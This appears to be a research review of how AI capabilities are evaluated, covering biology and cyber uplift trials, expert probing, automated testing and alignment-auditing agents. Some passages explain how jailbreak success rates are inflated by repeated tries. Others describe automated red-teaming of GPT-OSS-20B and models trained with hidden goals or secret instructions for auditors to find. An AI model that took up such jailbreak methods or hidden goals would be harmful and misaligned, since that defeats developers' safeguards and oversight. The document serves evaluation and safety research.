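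Kirgis and colleagues repeated the experiment on one paper with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own Codex harness. This agent made the opposite budgeting mistake, spending its $3,000 in just over two days with nearly 100 hours left. It found a better dataset than the first agent had, but its experiments were still too small and its paper still made no new contribution. The failures therefore weren't limited to one model or harness.

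Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew they were reading an AI's work. They also had their own answers to the same questions and may have favoured their own approach. The original authors had worked for much longer than six days, and the study had no human comparison group with the same deadline. Some of the lead researchers are known for doubting that AI will soon reach runaway self-improvement, which they disclose as a possible bias. The researchers also could not test Claude Fable 5, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its ability to do AI research. But the reviews were clear-cut, and the agents left so much of their budget unused that more time would probably not have helped.

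AI systems have done better at getting papers past blind reviewers. In 2025, a conference workshop accepted a paper by Sakana's AI Scientist, and a main conference accepted one by Intology's Zochi, with some human help in preparing the manuscript. Kirgis and colleagues consider this weak evidence, because a developer can submit many papers and announce only the acceptances. If each poor paper had a 10% chance of being accepted, ten submissions would produce at least one acceptance 65% of the time. Peer review is also inconsistent. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review had been repeated.

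### Beginners in a biology laboratory

Biology involves manual laboratory work, which a written benchmark cannot test. Leading models outscore experts on written tests of laboratory planning and troubleshooting. Governments and AI companies worry that such models could help untrained people produce dangerous viruses.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest trial so far of whether LLMs help novices with laboratory work, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together model the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly gave about half of them access to leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with some safety filters switched off. The others had only the internet.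 Nobody taught either group laboratory techniques.

The main outcome was whether participants completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 participants with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without. At the rates they saw, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates is 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI making success more than twice as likely or much less likely.

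Results on the individual tasks suggest a modest benefit from AI. In cell culture (keeping cells alive and growing), 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance, but the AI group also succeeded about six days sooner on average. The researchers also divided the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, the share of participants who reached the step was higher in the AI group. In an analysis they added afterwards, they pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

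Hong and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap between the benchmarks and the trial. Experts write the benchmark questions in technical language, whereas a beginner may not know what to ask and may not recognise a wrong answer. This mattered in molecular cloning, where participants had to assemble pieces of DNA and the models often gave them wrong sequences and reagents. The AI group requested materials sooner than the other group but was no more likely to request the right ones.

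The other explanation is that the participants did not get all the help the models could give. They had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. However, people who used the models more did not do better at cell culture, the only task with enough successes to check this. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which suggests that some of what they lacked was easier to learn by watching than by reading.

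Both explanations can be partly true. The first would mean that the benchmarks overstate what a beginner gains from a model, and the second that the trial understates what a better-trained beginner could gain. The models date from mid-2025, so neither explanation shows what a beginner could do with a current one.

Biologists who assess a model can find errors that a benchmark's answer key doesn't cover, which is valuable once scores approach the maximum. But they also ask precise questions and easily ignore bad suggestions, so a favourable assessment from them could be right about how much a trained scientist would gain from the model and still overstate how much a beginner would.

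### A trial that missed what agents could do

A computer security trial shows how quickly a finding that AI models give little benefit can go out of date. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that RAND, a research organisation, ran for the AI Security Institute between September 2025 and January 2026. The 157 participants attempted three simulated multi-stage attacks. Half of them could use AI models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

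Most of the differences in completion rates were not statistically significant. Almost nobody finished the harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by five among people with technical training. Refusals may have reduced the benefit, since half of the participants with AI had at least one request turned down.

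RAND then gave the same challenges to Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, report that the agent solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The human participants had been given eight hours. The researchers used simple prompts that required almost no security knowledge, and intervened only when a process hung. These models were already available when RAND published the human trial's results in May.

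The results may slightly overstate the agents' ability. In at least one case, a model used progress that a different model had already made on the same target, which saved it time and money. Evaluators would normally reset the target between runs to prevent this.

#### Newer model or better setup

Between its two studies, RAND switched to newer models, let them run commands themselves, and removed the need for a human to pass information back and forth. Because it made these changes together, the studies can't show how much each one contributed.

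Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) made some of the missing comparisons in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*. They ran three Claude models in four harnesses on 17 new challenges from a university hacking competition. The table shows how many challenges each combination of model and harness solved.

| Harness | Haiku 3.5 | Opus 4.1 | Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
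| A company's proprietary agent | 3 | 10 | 12 |
| Claude Code | 3 | 8 | 11 |
| NYU Agent | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Cybench | 1 | 2 | 3 |

In Tang and colleagues' results, the harness mattered about as much as the model. Success rates range from 15% to 49% across models, averaged over harnesses, and from 12% to 49% across harnesses, averaged over models. They conclude that the model is the main bottleneck because Haiku 3.5 did poorly with every harness, but the Cybench harness also did poorly with every model.

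This effect is larger than the one in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, probably because the two weaker harnesses restricted which tools the model could use. One of them failed on the web challenges because its network tool could not keep an interactive session open.

The Opus 4.1 column is the most useful for interpreting RAND's trial, because participants could use that model. In Claude Code, it solved eight of the 17 challenges on its own. A 2025 model could therefore already do a good deal of hacking autonomously, and RAND's participants may have drawn out only part of that ability. Tang and colleagues saw this among 41 people who entered the competition with a chat assistant. Poor prompts and missing context often held them back more than the model's reasoning did. The best autonomous agent outscored all but one of the human teams.

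The newer models probably contributed too. Within Claude Code, replacing Opus 4.1 with Sonnet 4.5 raised the total from eight to 11, and RAND's rerun used later models than either. With only 17 challenges, though, a difference of three could be due to chance.

Adding a person to the test can also raise an agent's result if that person has the relevant knowledge. The developers of the proprietary agent returned to the five challenges it had failed with Sonnet 4.5 and helped it solve two of them. In one, the agent had used up its budget trying to run a graphical program on a machine with no display. A person with experience of reverse engineering (working out how a finished program works) told it to analyse the code instead, supplied a file that a firewall had blocked, and prompted it to look at more of the code.

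None of this shows exactly how much of the jump on RAND's challenges came from the changed setup and how much from the newer models, because the competition used different challenges. RAND could estimate this much more precisely by running Opus 4.1 in Claude Code on its own challenges. If the older model solved most of them, the changed setup would explain most of the jump, and if it solved almost none, the newer models would. The experiment would be cheap, since Opus 4.1 in Claude Code cost about $16 per challenge in Tang and colleagues' tests.

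That would still leave the claim about novices untested. RAND's researchers operated the agent themselves, and they infer from the simplicity of their prompts that anyone who can install Claude Code could do the same. The inference is plausible, but the earlier trial is a reason to test it with real novices, because participants got much less out of the models than experts had expected from the benchmarks.

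## How expert probing errs

Benchmarks are not the only tests that overstate what a model can do. Expert probing does too, and it also misses abilities.

### Looking where one expects to find something

In software, exploratory testing means designing each test based on the last result instead of following written test cases. For *Exploratory Testing* (2017), researchers held focus groups with testers, and every group said that exploring finds more of the significant defects. One participant added that this may hold only "if you know what the faults may be". Someone testing a text editor has a good idea of the possible faults because the manual describes what the program should do. No manual lists everything a new AI model can do, so experts have to guess what to look for from earlier models and their own field. A virologist, for example, will test a model on virology and is unlikely to discover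 that it plays chess.

Neuropsychologists, who test people for the effects of brain injury and disease, have argued about a similar problem for decades. Some give every patient the same set of tests, such as the Halstead-Reitan battery, which can take most of a day. They argue that clinicians who choose tests to fit the complaint will overlook problems they don't suspect, and that scores are easier to interpret when every patient takes the same tests. Supporters of choosing tests for each patient reply that a fixed set wastes a tired patient's time on functions that are plainly intact. They also want to follow up on how a patient fails, since two people can get the same low score for different reasons. Many clinicians compromise by giving everyone a standard core of tests and adding others to suit the patient.

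Comparisons haven't settled the dispute because they tend to set one list of tests against another. This can show which list better separates injured patients from healthy people, but not how well clinicians choose tests as they go.

Both sides' arguments apply to AI models, but some of the constraints don't. A model doesn't get tired, and evaluators can start each test with a copy that has no memory of the last one. They can use both approaches on the same model, and the main reason not to is cost. Fixed batteries also have an advantage with patients that they lack with models, because clinicians can compare a patient with large samples of other people and know which difficulties tend to occur together. Evaluators have far fewer models to compare, the models change every few months, and their strengths need not cluster as people's do.

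Evaluators can still borrow the fixed battery's main safeguard, a list of what to cover. *An experiment on the effectiveness and efficiency of exploratory testing* (Afzal, Ghazi and colleagues, 2014) describes a way to keep such a list without scripting the tests. Testers work in time-limited sessions, each with a written mission, and report to a test lead afterwards. When the subject is an AI model, the lead could use the collected missions to find areas nobody had examined and reserve some sessions for them, preferably with testers from other fields.

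### Reporting successes without the failures

Experts seldom publish when they find nothing. Terence Tao has made this complaint about AI results in mathematics. In *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), he also blames non-scientific incentives for the poor quality of the public evidence.

Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven built a database of AI attempts at Erdős problems that covers failures as well as successes. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* reports that it showed success rates of only 1–2% in early 2026, with the successes clustered around the easier problems. At that rate, one attempt at each of 650 problems would produce about 7 to 13 solutions. Anyone who heard only about the solutions would greatly overestimate the chance that the next attempt would work. Adamczewski and Bloom cite a similar result from a more systematic search, in which an AI agent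 resolved nine of the 353 formal statements of Erdős problems it attempted, or 2.5%.

Leaving out the number of tries also makes it hard to compare one expert's results with another's. Red teams often report an attack success rate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that this rate is the share of goals the attackers achieved, not the share of attacks that worked, and that studies differ in how many tries they allow for each goal.

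Their main example concerns jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. Huang and colleagues had reported that their jailbreak succeeded on 89% of harmful requests to a Llama 2 model, compared with 31% for a rival method. But Huang's method made 392 tries at each request, eight at each of 49 settings for how the model picks its next word. Another model chose the most promising answer, and the request counted as a success if that answer was harmful. The rival method searched for a string of characters to add to the request, then got a single answer. If a jailbreak works on 1% of tries, 392 tries will produce at least one success 98% of the time. The comparison therefore doesn't show which method is better.

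Chouldechova and colleagues reran part of the experiment with 100 requests, sampling 49 answers to each request at every setting. The success rate for a single try stayed at about 20% at nearly all settings, but the share of requests with at least one success rose as the settings made the model's choices more random. Much of the apparent benefit of those settings therefore came from counting the best of many tries.

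Chouldechova and colleagues also tested whether elaborate jailbreaks beat simply asking again. Chu and colleagues had compared 17 jailbreaks, allowing each about 50 tries, but had tried the plain requests only once. On one version of Llama 2, the plain requests succeeded 31% of the time and the best jailbreak 88%. When Chouldechova and colleagues made each plain request 50 times, with the model set to give highly random outputs, 83% succeeded at least once. The two teams used different automatic judges, so 83% and 88% aren't strictly comparable. But many of the other jailbreaks scored below 60%, which suggests that much of the jailbreaks' apparent success came from repeated tries rather than skill.

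Comparing the five Erdős conjectures that GPT-6 Astra solved across all its attempts with another model's score from a single run would exaggerate the difference between the two models. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) compares OpenAI's October ratio of results to problems, about 9%, with a 45% rate from an earlier announcement by the company. Without the full lists of problems and the budget for each attempt, nobody can tell whether the lower figure reflects harder problems, less computing power or a different way of counting.

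The remedy is to log every attempt, including its cost and the reason for stopping, and to report the success rates for a single try and for the whole series. Testers have to set this up before they begin. Chouldechova and colleagues found that they often couldn't correct published comparisons because the logs weren't detailed enough. They don't ask for this when a red team only wants to show that a behaviour is possible.

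### Hints that supply part of the answer

Suppose solving a problem depends on three choices, and a model makes each one correctly one time in ten. On its own, the model will solve the problem about once in 1,000 attempts. A tester who suggests the right option for two of them raises this to one in ten. The finished solution looks the same in both cases, so readers can't judge the model's contribution without seeing the conversation.

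Outsiders can seldom check whether an expert's prompts gave the model hints. Adamczewski and Bloom note that mathematically sophisticated users were probably behind several of the announced results in mathematics, and that the prompts remain unpublished. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of its October proofs. Summaries of the model's attempts are available for the same ten. Most of the October results came from one fixed procedure, which leaves less room for hints than a long conversation does, but outsiders can't check the wording of the unpublished prompts.

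Hints can also conceal an ability. *StabilityBench* (Kondrup, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a conversation changes a model's answers to ordinary benchmark questions. It added misleading remarks, such as "Note: the area is 0" before a geometry problem, or a follow-up message that pushed the model towards a particular answer. In tests of nine models, performance fell considerably on three of the four benchmarks. Some answers also changed from wrong to right, although part of that is probably ordinary variation between attempts. An expert who confidently suggests the wrong approach could therefore record a failure on a problem that the model would have solved alone.

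A tester who knows how a problem was resolved can give the model a hint. The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* objects that OpenAI had no control when it announced in May 2026 that an unreleased model had disproved the unit-distance conjecture. To show that the model was a step forward, OpenAI needed to show that earlier models could not find the same disproof, and a mathematician had since got the publicly available GPT-5.5 Pro to reproduce it. The objection is fair, but the reproduction needs a control too. Erdős had believed the conjecture, so a tester who tells a model to look for a counterexample gives it information that mathematicians lacked for 80 years. Unless the mathematician kept that information out of the prompts, the test shows only what GPT-5.5 Pro can do with help.

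The most reliable safeguard is to have someone who doesn't know the answer run the session and a specialist grade it afterwards. When the session requires expert decisions along the way, this is impractical, but the expert can publish the full transcript and then repeat the task from the beginning without the suggestions. It also helps to give the same suggestions to a weaker model, because if that model succeeds too, the suggestions probably account for much of the original success.

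### When experts reach different verdicts

In October 2025, Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president of science, claimed on X that GPT-5 had solved ten Erdős problems that nobody had solved before, and had advanced the work on another 11. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, the mathematician Mark Sellke had earlier described the ten more carefully, as problems "listed as open". Thomas Bloom, whose website had listed them, called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation". The Decoder explains that "open" on the site meant only that Bloom didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published solutions he had missed. The researchers admitted the mistake and deleted most of the posts.

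Checking the proofs would not have exposed this error, because it concerned where the solutions came from. Bloom could correct it at once because he knew how he had compiled the list. GPT-5 had shown a real ability to find relevant papers in a scattered literature, but Weil's post credited it with a different ability.

A few months later, GPT-5.2 Pro produced a proof for Erdős problem 281 that was checked more carefully. The Decoder reports that Tao compared it with earlier proofs, which may have influenced the model, and found it "rather different". Tao had already confirmed the first solution an AI found autonomously, dated 4 January 2026. Weil's October claim was therefore false when he made it, although within three months models began to do what he had described.

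Verdicts can also differ because nobody has defined success precisely. The scan of curl reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, but the project's own security team accepted only one. In red teaming, the disagreement can begin with the choice of requests. Chu and colleagues' collection of "harmful" requests included one for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the collection's ten requests about political activities and judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy in one case, be borderline in seven and be clearly acceptable in two. A model that answered all ten would look very unsafe by the first team's standard and mostly harmless by the second's.

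Using the same grader for every model doesn't fully solve the problem, because the grader may make different mistakes on different models. If α is the true rate of harmful answers, the measured rate will on average be

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where TPR is the share of harmful answers that the grader catches and FPR is the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. Suppose two models both give harmful answers half the time. On the first model's answers, the grader catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 30% of the harmless ones, for a measured rate of 60%. On the second's, it catches 76% and wrongly flags 16%, for a measured rate of 46%. The grader is right 80% of the time on each model, yet the first appears much less safe. Something similar happened with Claude 2.1, an older Anthropic model. Researchers found that their graders often mistook one of its safe ways of responding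 for a harmful one, and rarely made that mistake with other models.

Evaluators can reduce these disagreements by writing down what counts as success before the first attempt and hiding the model's identity from the graders, as First Proof did with its referees. They should also check the grader's error rates separately for each model. This matters as much when grading abilities as when grading harmful answers, since a grader may be more impressed by one model's writing style than another's.

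A finding that passes these checks still needs a second team to repeat it, starting from the original task rather than the first team's transcript. The second team also needs enough tries. If the model succeeds on one try in three, it takes eight tries to have a 95% chance of at least one success.

A second team also finds things the first missed. *Are Test Cases Needed?* (Itkonen and Mäntylä, 2013) cites a review of software-testing experiments, which concluded that combining different testers' results finds more faults than combining different techniques.

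### Scripted and exploratory testing compared

Researchers have compared the two approaches directly in software testing, where the correct answers are easier to establish. In three experiments, participants tested jEdit, a text editor in which the researchers had planted extra defects. They either wrote test cases and followed them or explored the program freely. Juha Itkonen, Mika Mäntylä and Casper Lassenius published the original experiment in 2007. Itkonen and Mäntylä then repeated it with different students, and Afzal and colleagues ran a version that included professionals.

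| Experiment | Participants | Time allowed | Defects found per person | False reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (2007) | 79 students, who used both methods | 90 minutes per method, plus about 7 hours beforehand to write test cases | 6.37 scripted, 7.04 exploratory | Twice as many when scripted |
| Itkonen and Mäntylä | 51 students, who used both methods | No limit | No significant difference | More when scripted |
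| Afzal and colleagues | 46 students and 24 professionals, half using each method | 90 minutes, including writing test cases | 1.83 scripted, 8.34 exploratory | 44 scripted, 27 exploratory |

The experiments allowed different amounts of time for writing test cases, which may explain why their results seem to conflict on whether exploratory testing finds more defects. In the 2007 experiment, students wrote the test cases for scripted testing before the 90 minutes of testing began. The difference in defects found was small and not statistically significant (p = 0.088), but scripted testing took 8.5 hours in total and exploratory testing took 1.5. Afzal and colleagues made the scripted group write its test cases during the 90 minutes. Their exploratory testers found about as many defects as those in 2007, but their scripted testers found far fewer. This fits Itkonen and Mäntylä's hypothesis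 that time pressure hurts scripted testing more than exploratory testing.

In Afzal and colleagues' experiment, exploratory testing did especially well on complicated defects. The exploratory group found 30 defects that appeared only after a combination of three or more inputs or actions, while the scripted group found two. These made up 10% of the exploratory group's finds and 3% of the scripted group's, so the gap isn't only due to the exploratory group finding more defects overall. This is encouraging for expert probing, since some rare abilities also depend on an unusual combination of conditions. Exploratory testing had no advantage on errors in the user manual, where each group found five.

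The results for false reports are harder to interpret. Afzal and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the exploratory and scripted groups. They also give the exploratory group's total as 27, but their separate counts of 35 from students and nine from professionals add up to 44. If 44 is correct, both groups made the same number of false reports, but these would make up about 13% of the exploratory group's reports, compared with 41% of the scripted group's. None of the three experiments supports the common worry that people who explore freely will report more defects that don't exist.

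A false report here is one that the researchers could not reproduce or understand, or that duplicated another report from the same person. Some participants in *Exploratory Testing* pointed out that reproduction can be difficult even with ordinary software. Checking a claim about an AI model's ability is often harder, because the model may not give the same answer twice.

The time comparison also depends on how often evaluators reuse the tests. At the rates in the 2007 experiment, testing ten versions of a program by hand would take 22 hours with test cases, including seven hours to write them, and 15 hours by exploring. If a computer could run the test cases, the repeated runs would take testers almost no time, and most of the remaining work would be writing the cases. Fixed benchmarks for AI models usually work this way, so these experiments overstate how much time expert probing would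 save over many models.

The experiments provide less evidence about finding an ability that nobody suspects. All the testers, including the exploratory ones, received a list of features to test. The defects were also common. One of the two sets of features in the original experiment had 48 known defects, so a tester could miss most of them and still find several. An expert looking for a rare ability in a new AI model has no such list and may have only one thing to find.

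## Automated open-ended testing

An expert can try only a limited number of ideas, and a fixed suite doesn't allow follow-up on a surprising answer. A language model that writes its own tests might overcome both limits, because it can invent thousands of tasks and adapt them to what the tested model does. Researchers have built several such systems, although most search for failures or bad behaviour rather than abilities.

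### Automated Capability Discovery

In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, Lu, Hu and Clune (2025) have one model, the proposer, invent tasks for another, the subject. The same model can serve as both. The process starts with an archive of trivial tasks, such as repeating "Hello, world!", then runs through four steps thousands of times.

1. The proposer reads some tasks from the archive and writes a new kind of task as a short Python program, with two examples, instructions and a scoring rule.
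2. It sees how the subject did on a trial run and can revise the task several times, to fix mistakes or adjust the difficulty.
3. GPT-4o compares the task with the five most similar ones in the archive and rejects it unless it is "interestingly new".
4. The subject makes five attempts and passes if at least 60% succeed. The task then joins the archive as a capability or a failure.

If a task has a single correct answer, the program checks it. Otherwise GPT-4o acts as judge.

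When GPT-4o both proposed the tasks and was tested on them, 5,000 rounds cost $450 and produced 1,330 tasks, or about 34 cents per task kept. The tasks ranged from logic puzzles to drafting contracts. At the end, about one proposal in five still counted as new.

The choice of proposer affects which topics the search covers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced 2,873 tasks for the same subject model, many on topics such as quantum-inspired biology or languages for alien species. But a new topic doesn't always require a new ability. Inventing a language for creatures that navigate by echo probably takes much the same skill as inventing one for creatures on a gas planet.

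Three shorter runs with GPT-4o as proposer covered similar areas, which Lu and colleagues present as a sign of stability. The overlap also suggests that repeating the search with the same proposer would leave the same gaps. Lu and colleagues recommend using several different proposers.

#### Grading errors and doubtful surprises

Crowdworkers who had used language models checked a sample of GPT-4o's tasks and answers. They considered 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. The automatic grading matched their verdicts on the answers with an F1 score of 0.86. F1 combines the share of answers passed by the grader that people also accepted with the share of answers accepted by people that the grader also passed.

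This measure gives graders high scores when most answers pass, and GPT-4o passed 89% of its own 1,330 tasks. A grader that passed every answer would also score 0.86 if people accepted three-quarters of them.

Crowdworkers and the automatic grader agreed less on tasks that the crowdworkers rated very difficult, where an unusual ability would be most interesting. The crowdworkers accepted far fewer answers as the tasks became harder, while the automatic pass rate hardly changed. They had at most two minutes per task, so their verdicts on the hardest ones may also be unreliable. The automatic grader also sometimes rejected correct answers, such as a formula for the volume of a truncated cone.

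The crowdworkers called about 37% of the results surprising, which was too many to be useful, and a model's choices didn't match the researchers' own. Lu and colleagues therefore picked out the surprising results by hand.

The failures the researchers selected are more convincing than the successes. In one, GPT-4o had to add 3 to 5, double the result and subtract 4, and it answered 10 instead of 12. One success they highlight is a 17-clue variant of Einstein's riddle, a logic puzzle about five neighbours. They could not find this variant online. But the version in their appendix has 15 clues and is almost word for word the zebra puzzle, which has circulated since the 1960s, so GPT-4o may have remembered the answer.

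In another task counted as a success, GPT-4o had to describe an object from three views. The side view was a rectangle with a triangle on top, so the object must have upright walls, but GPT-4o called it a square pyramid. Both the grader and the researchers seem to have accepted this wrong answer.

#### What the method can reach

The pass mark of three successes in five attempts can miss abilities that appear only occasionally. A subject that solves a task in 5% of attempts has a 23% chance of succeeding at least once in five, but only about a 0.1% chance of passing, so the archive would almost always record the task as a failure. To find rare abilities, an evaluator could instead check the answer whenever a task has at least one success, and run that task many more times.

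The experiments could reveal only abilities that show in a single text answer of up to 1,000 tokens, which excludes most of what Claude Mythos Preview did with tools over long attempts. The proposer also has to think of the task, and something has to grade the answer. GPT-4o can write a program that checks a magic square even if it can't solve one, but it has no comparable check for a legal argument. GPT-4o passed all 41 of its own tasks in the group on legal texts, which may reflect lenient grading as much as legal skill.

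These models date from 2024. Lu and colleagues expect newer reasoning models to be better at proposing tasks, which would help most with tasks that are hard to invent but easy to check.

### Task elicitation

In *Adaptively profiling models with task elicitation*, Brown, Balehannina and colleagues (2025) narrow the search by starting from an existing benchmark. A profiling model is given the questions the tested model got right and wrong, along with the tested model's written reasoning. It proposes a possible weakness and writes new questions to test for it. The system keeps a varied set of questions that the tested model answers wrongly, then groups them and describes the weaknesses in plain language.

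The method found hundreds of weaknesses in areas such as legal reasoning, forecasting and truthfulness, whereas a similar earlier method had produced only eight broad descriptions. For example, OpenAI's o3-mini tended to accept false claims repeated in the prompt.

The profiler's ability made a large difference. When DeepSeek-R1 wrote the forecasting questions, GPT-4o's answers broke the rules of probability nearly twice as badly as when Llama 3.1 70B wrote them. Seeing the tested model's reasoning helped the profiler write harder legal questions, but not harder questions about politeness or common misconceptions. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that their question sets are small and noisy compared with standard benchmarks. Producing about 50 successful questions takes roughly a million input tokens.

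Because the system keeps only failures, it can't reveal an unsuspected ability. However, evaluators could adapt one of its sorting rules, which prioritizes weaknesses that don't follow the models' usual ranking, such as questions that weak models answer correctly and strong ones don't. They could look instead for questions that one model solves and generally stronger models fail. These results would be the large residuals that a general factor doesn't explain, although the search would stay close to the original benchmark's subject.

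### Dynamic Boundary Evaluation

Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, search for tasks that a model passes about half the time, because tasks it always passes or always fails reveal little about its ability. They use the Rasch model, a simpler form of Ho and colleagues' formula, in which the chance of passing is p = σ(θ − β), where θ is the model's ability and β is the task's difficulty. The information about θ from one attempt is p(1 − p), which is greatest when p is 0.5 and about a fifth as large when p is 0.05.

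To set the scale, nine reference models attempted each task 40 times. The researchers kept tasks that at least one model passed between 20% and 80% of the time, and used them to estimate the ability of new models. If a new model's ability falls outside the range of the original nine, a search program creates tasks suited to its ability. The program combines a plain request with complications, such as a length limit, and receives a reward of 1 − 2|p̂ − 0.5|, where p̂ is the observed pass rate. It gradually favours the requests and complications that have earned the highest rewards.

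Among the nine reference models, stronger models received harder tasks (the rank correlations between ability and difficulty were 0.90 to 0.97). The researchers then tested five other models in four categories, and seven of the 20 estimates fell outside the original range. The method is therefore a promising way to address saturation when evaluators already know which skill they want to measure.

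The search is poorly suited to finding a rare ability. A task that the model solves once in 1,000 tries gets a reward of 0.002, so the search learns to avoid it. The stock of requests and complications also limits the search. For following instructions with constraints, 823 requests and 83 complications allow about 76 million combinations of one request and three complications, before the program removes incompatible ones, but they all test much the same skill.

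The other three categories are refusing harmful requests, wrongly refusing harmless ones, and resisting pressure to agree with the user. These are mostly tendencies, and a language model judges them. Repeating each task 40 times reduces random variation but not the judge's bias.

### Investigator agents and auditing tools

Transluce, a non-profit research lab, trains investigator agents to find prompts that bring out a particular behaviour. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (2025), the researchers specify the behaviour in advance. The agent first learns to take an answer and write a prompt that could have produced it, and then receives rewards for prompts that make the target behaviour more likely.

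This suits an evaluator who already suspects a specific ability, but not one looking for an ability that nobody has described. The agent's prompts can also contain hints, as an expert's can. In one published example, the agent's prompt asked outright for a text about someone who can't let go of their possessions and supplied phrases to use.

Rewards work poorly for rare behaviours because there are few successes to learn from, as was the case with the password-locked mathematics model. In *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a speaker describes Transluce's remedy, the propensity bound, which uses samples from a separate model to give the agent a smoother reward that it can learn from before the behaviour becomes common. Transluce's profile on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* page describes the result as a lower bound on how often, and how strongly, a model's answers fit a written description.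 A high bound is therefore evidence that the behaviour occurs, but the behaviour may still occur when the bound is low.

Auditing agents have a more open task, because they must work out what is unusual about a model. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an investigator agent examined a model trained to have a hidden goal. The agent found the goal in 13% of runs and tended to fixate on its early hypotheses.

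Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. If the runs were independent, four would be enough for a 43% chance of at least one success. So the agents in the larger group must have tended to miss the same things, or the program that pooled their findings must have left out some correct answers.

In *Automated AI Alignment Auditing*, the blogger kundan-kumarr reports a 70% success rate for another Anthropic agent, which explores models through open-ended conversation. The test used ten ordinary Claude models given secret instructions to behave oddly. *AuditBench* (2026) uses 56 models and 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, and runs its agent 16 times on each model with each set of tools. The agent's success depended on how the researchers had trained the behaviour into the model, so a discovery rate for one set of planted behaviours may not apply to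 another.

### Comparisons with human experts

Four human teams had already investigated the model with the hidden goal, and three of them found the goal. The teams succeeded more often than the agent, but four teams are too few to estimate a reliable success rate, and people and agents did not have equal time or money in the two studies.

In *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025) more directly compared an automated system with three AI safety experts and three other methods, giving each the same number of queries to OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. Their system starts with a curated collection of prompts, has a language model write and modify attacks, and keeps variants that work better or differ from earlier ones.

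| Method | Problems found | Categories with at least one problem, out of six |
|---|---|---|
| The new automated system | 47 | 6 |
| AdvPrompter, an earlier automated method | 23 | 6 |
| Published attack templates | 18 | 6 |
| Three human experts | 12 | 5 |
| Random prompts | 5 | 4 |

The system found almost four times as many problems as the experts, but part of its success came from human knowledge, since its total fell to 28 without the curated prompts. Doubling its prompt limit from 1,000 to 2,000 added only two problems, which is consistent with the earlier point that improving a test's focus helps more than making it larger. When the researchers removed the requirement to cover every category, the system still found 44 problems, but in only two of the six categories.

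The comparison used equal numbers of queries, but the system can test about 120 prompts a minute, so it might have done even better on an equal budget in dollars. But counting separate problems gives little credit to an expert who uses many queries to follow one important lead. The researchers also defined a problem broadly. One of their examples of leaked data involved realistic personal details that the model had made up.

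The study used three experts and one main target, so it is weak evidence even about safety failures, and it did not test the search for abilities. None of these studies fairly compares how well automated search and experts find unexpected abilities. A fair comparison would hide several abilities in a model, tell neither side what they were, and give both the same budget in dollars.

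## How to combine fixed tests and expert probing

Without such a comparison, nobody can say exactly how to divide the work between fixed suites, experts and automated search. Evaluators still have to test each new model, and official guidance increasingly recommends using several methods together.

### What rules and guidance ask for

The most explicit requirement is in the European Union's *Code of Practice* (2025), which sets out how developers of general-purpose AI can comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter must include open-ended testing in their evaluations, "with a view to identifying unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties". The same measure lists benchmarks, red-teaming and uplift studies as examples of evaluation methods. A signatory that ran only fixed benchmarks would therefore not meet the requirement, although the measure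 sets no minimum amount of open-ended testing.

Signing is voluntary. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) explains that companies can show compliance in other ways and that the European Commission can enforce the underlying rules from 2 August 2026. The safety chapter applies only to the most capable models. In an explainer on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the chapter's drafters assumed that it would cover about 5 to 15 companies.

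The Code also requires signatories to use state-of-the-art elicitation methods and to match the skills and resources of the people who might misuse the model, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). The institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic had reported flexible token limits in its hacking tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and results from five attempts in some of its weapons-related tests.

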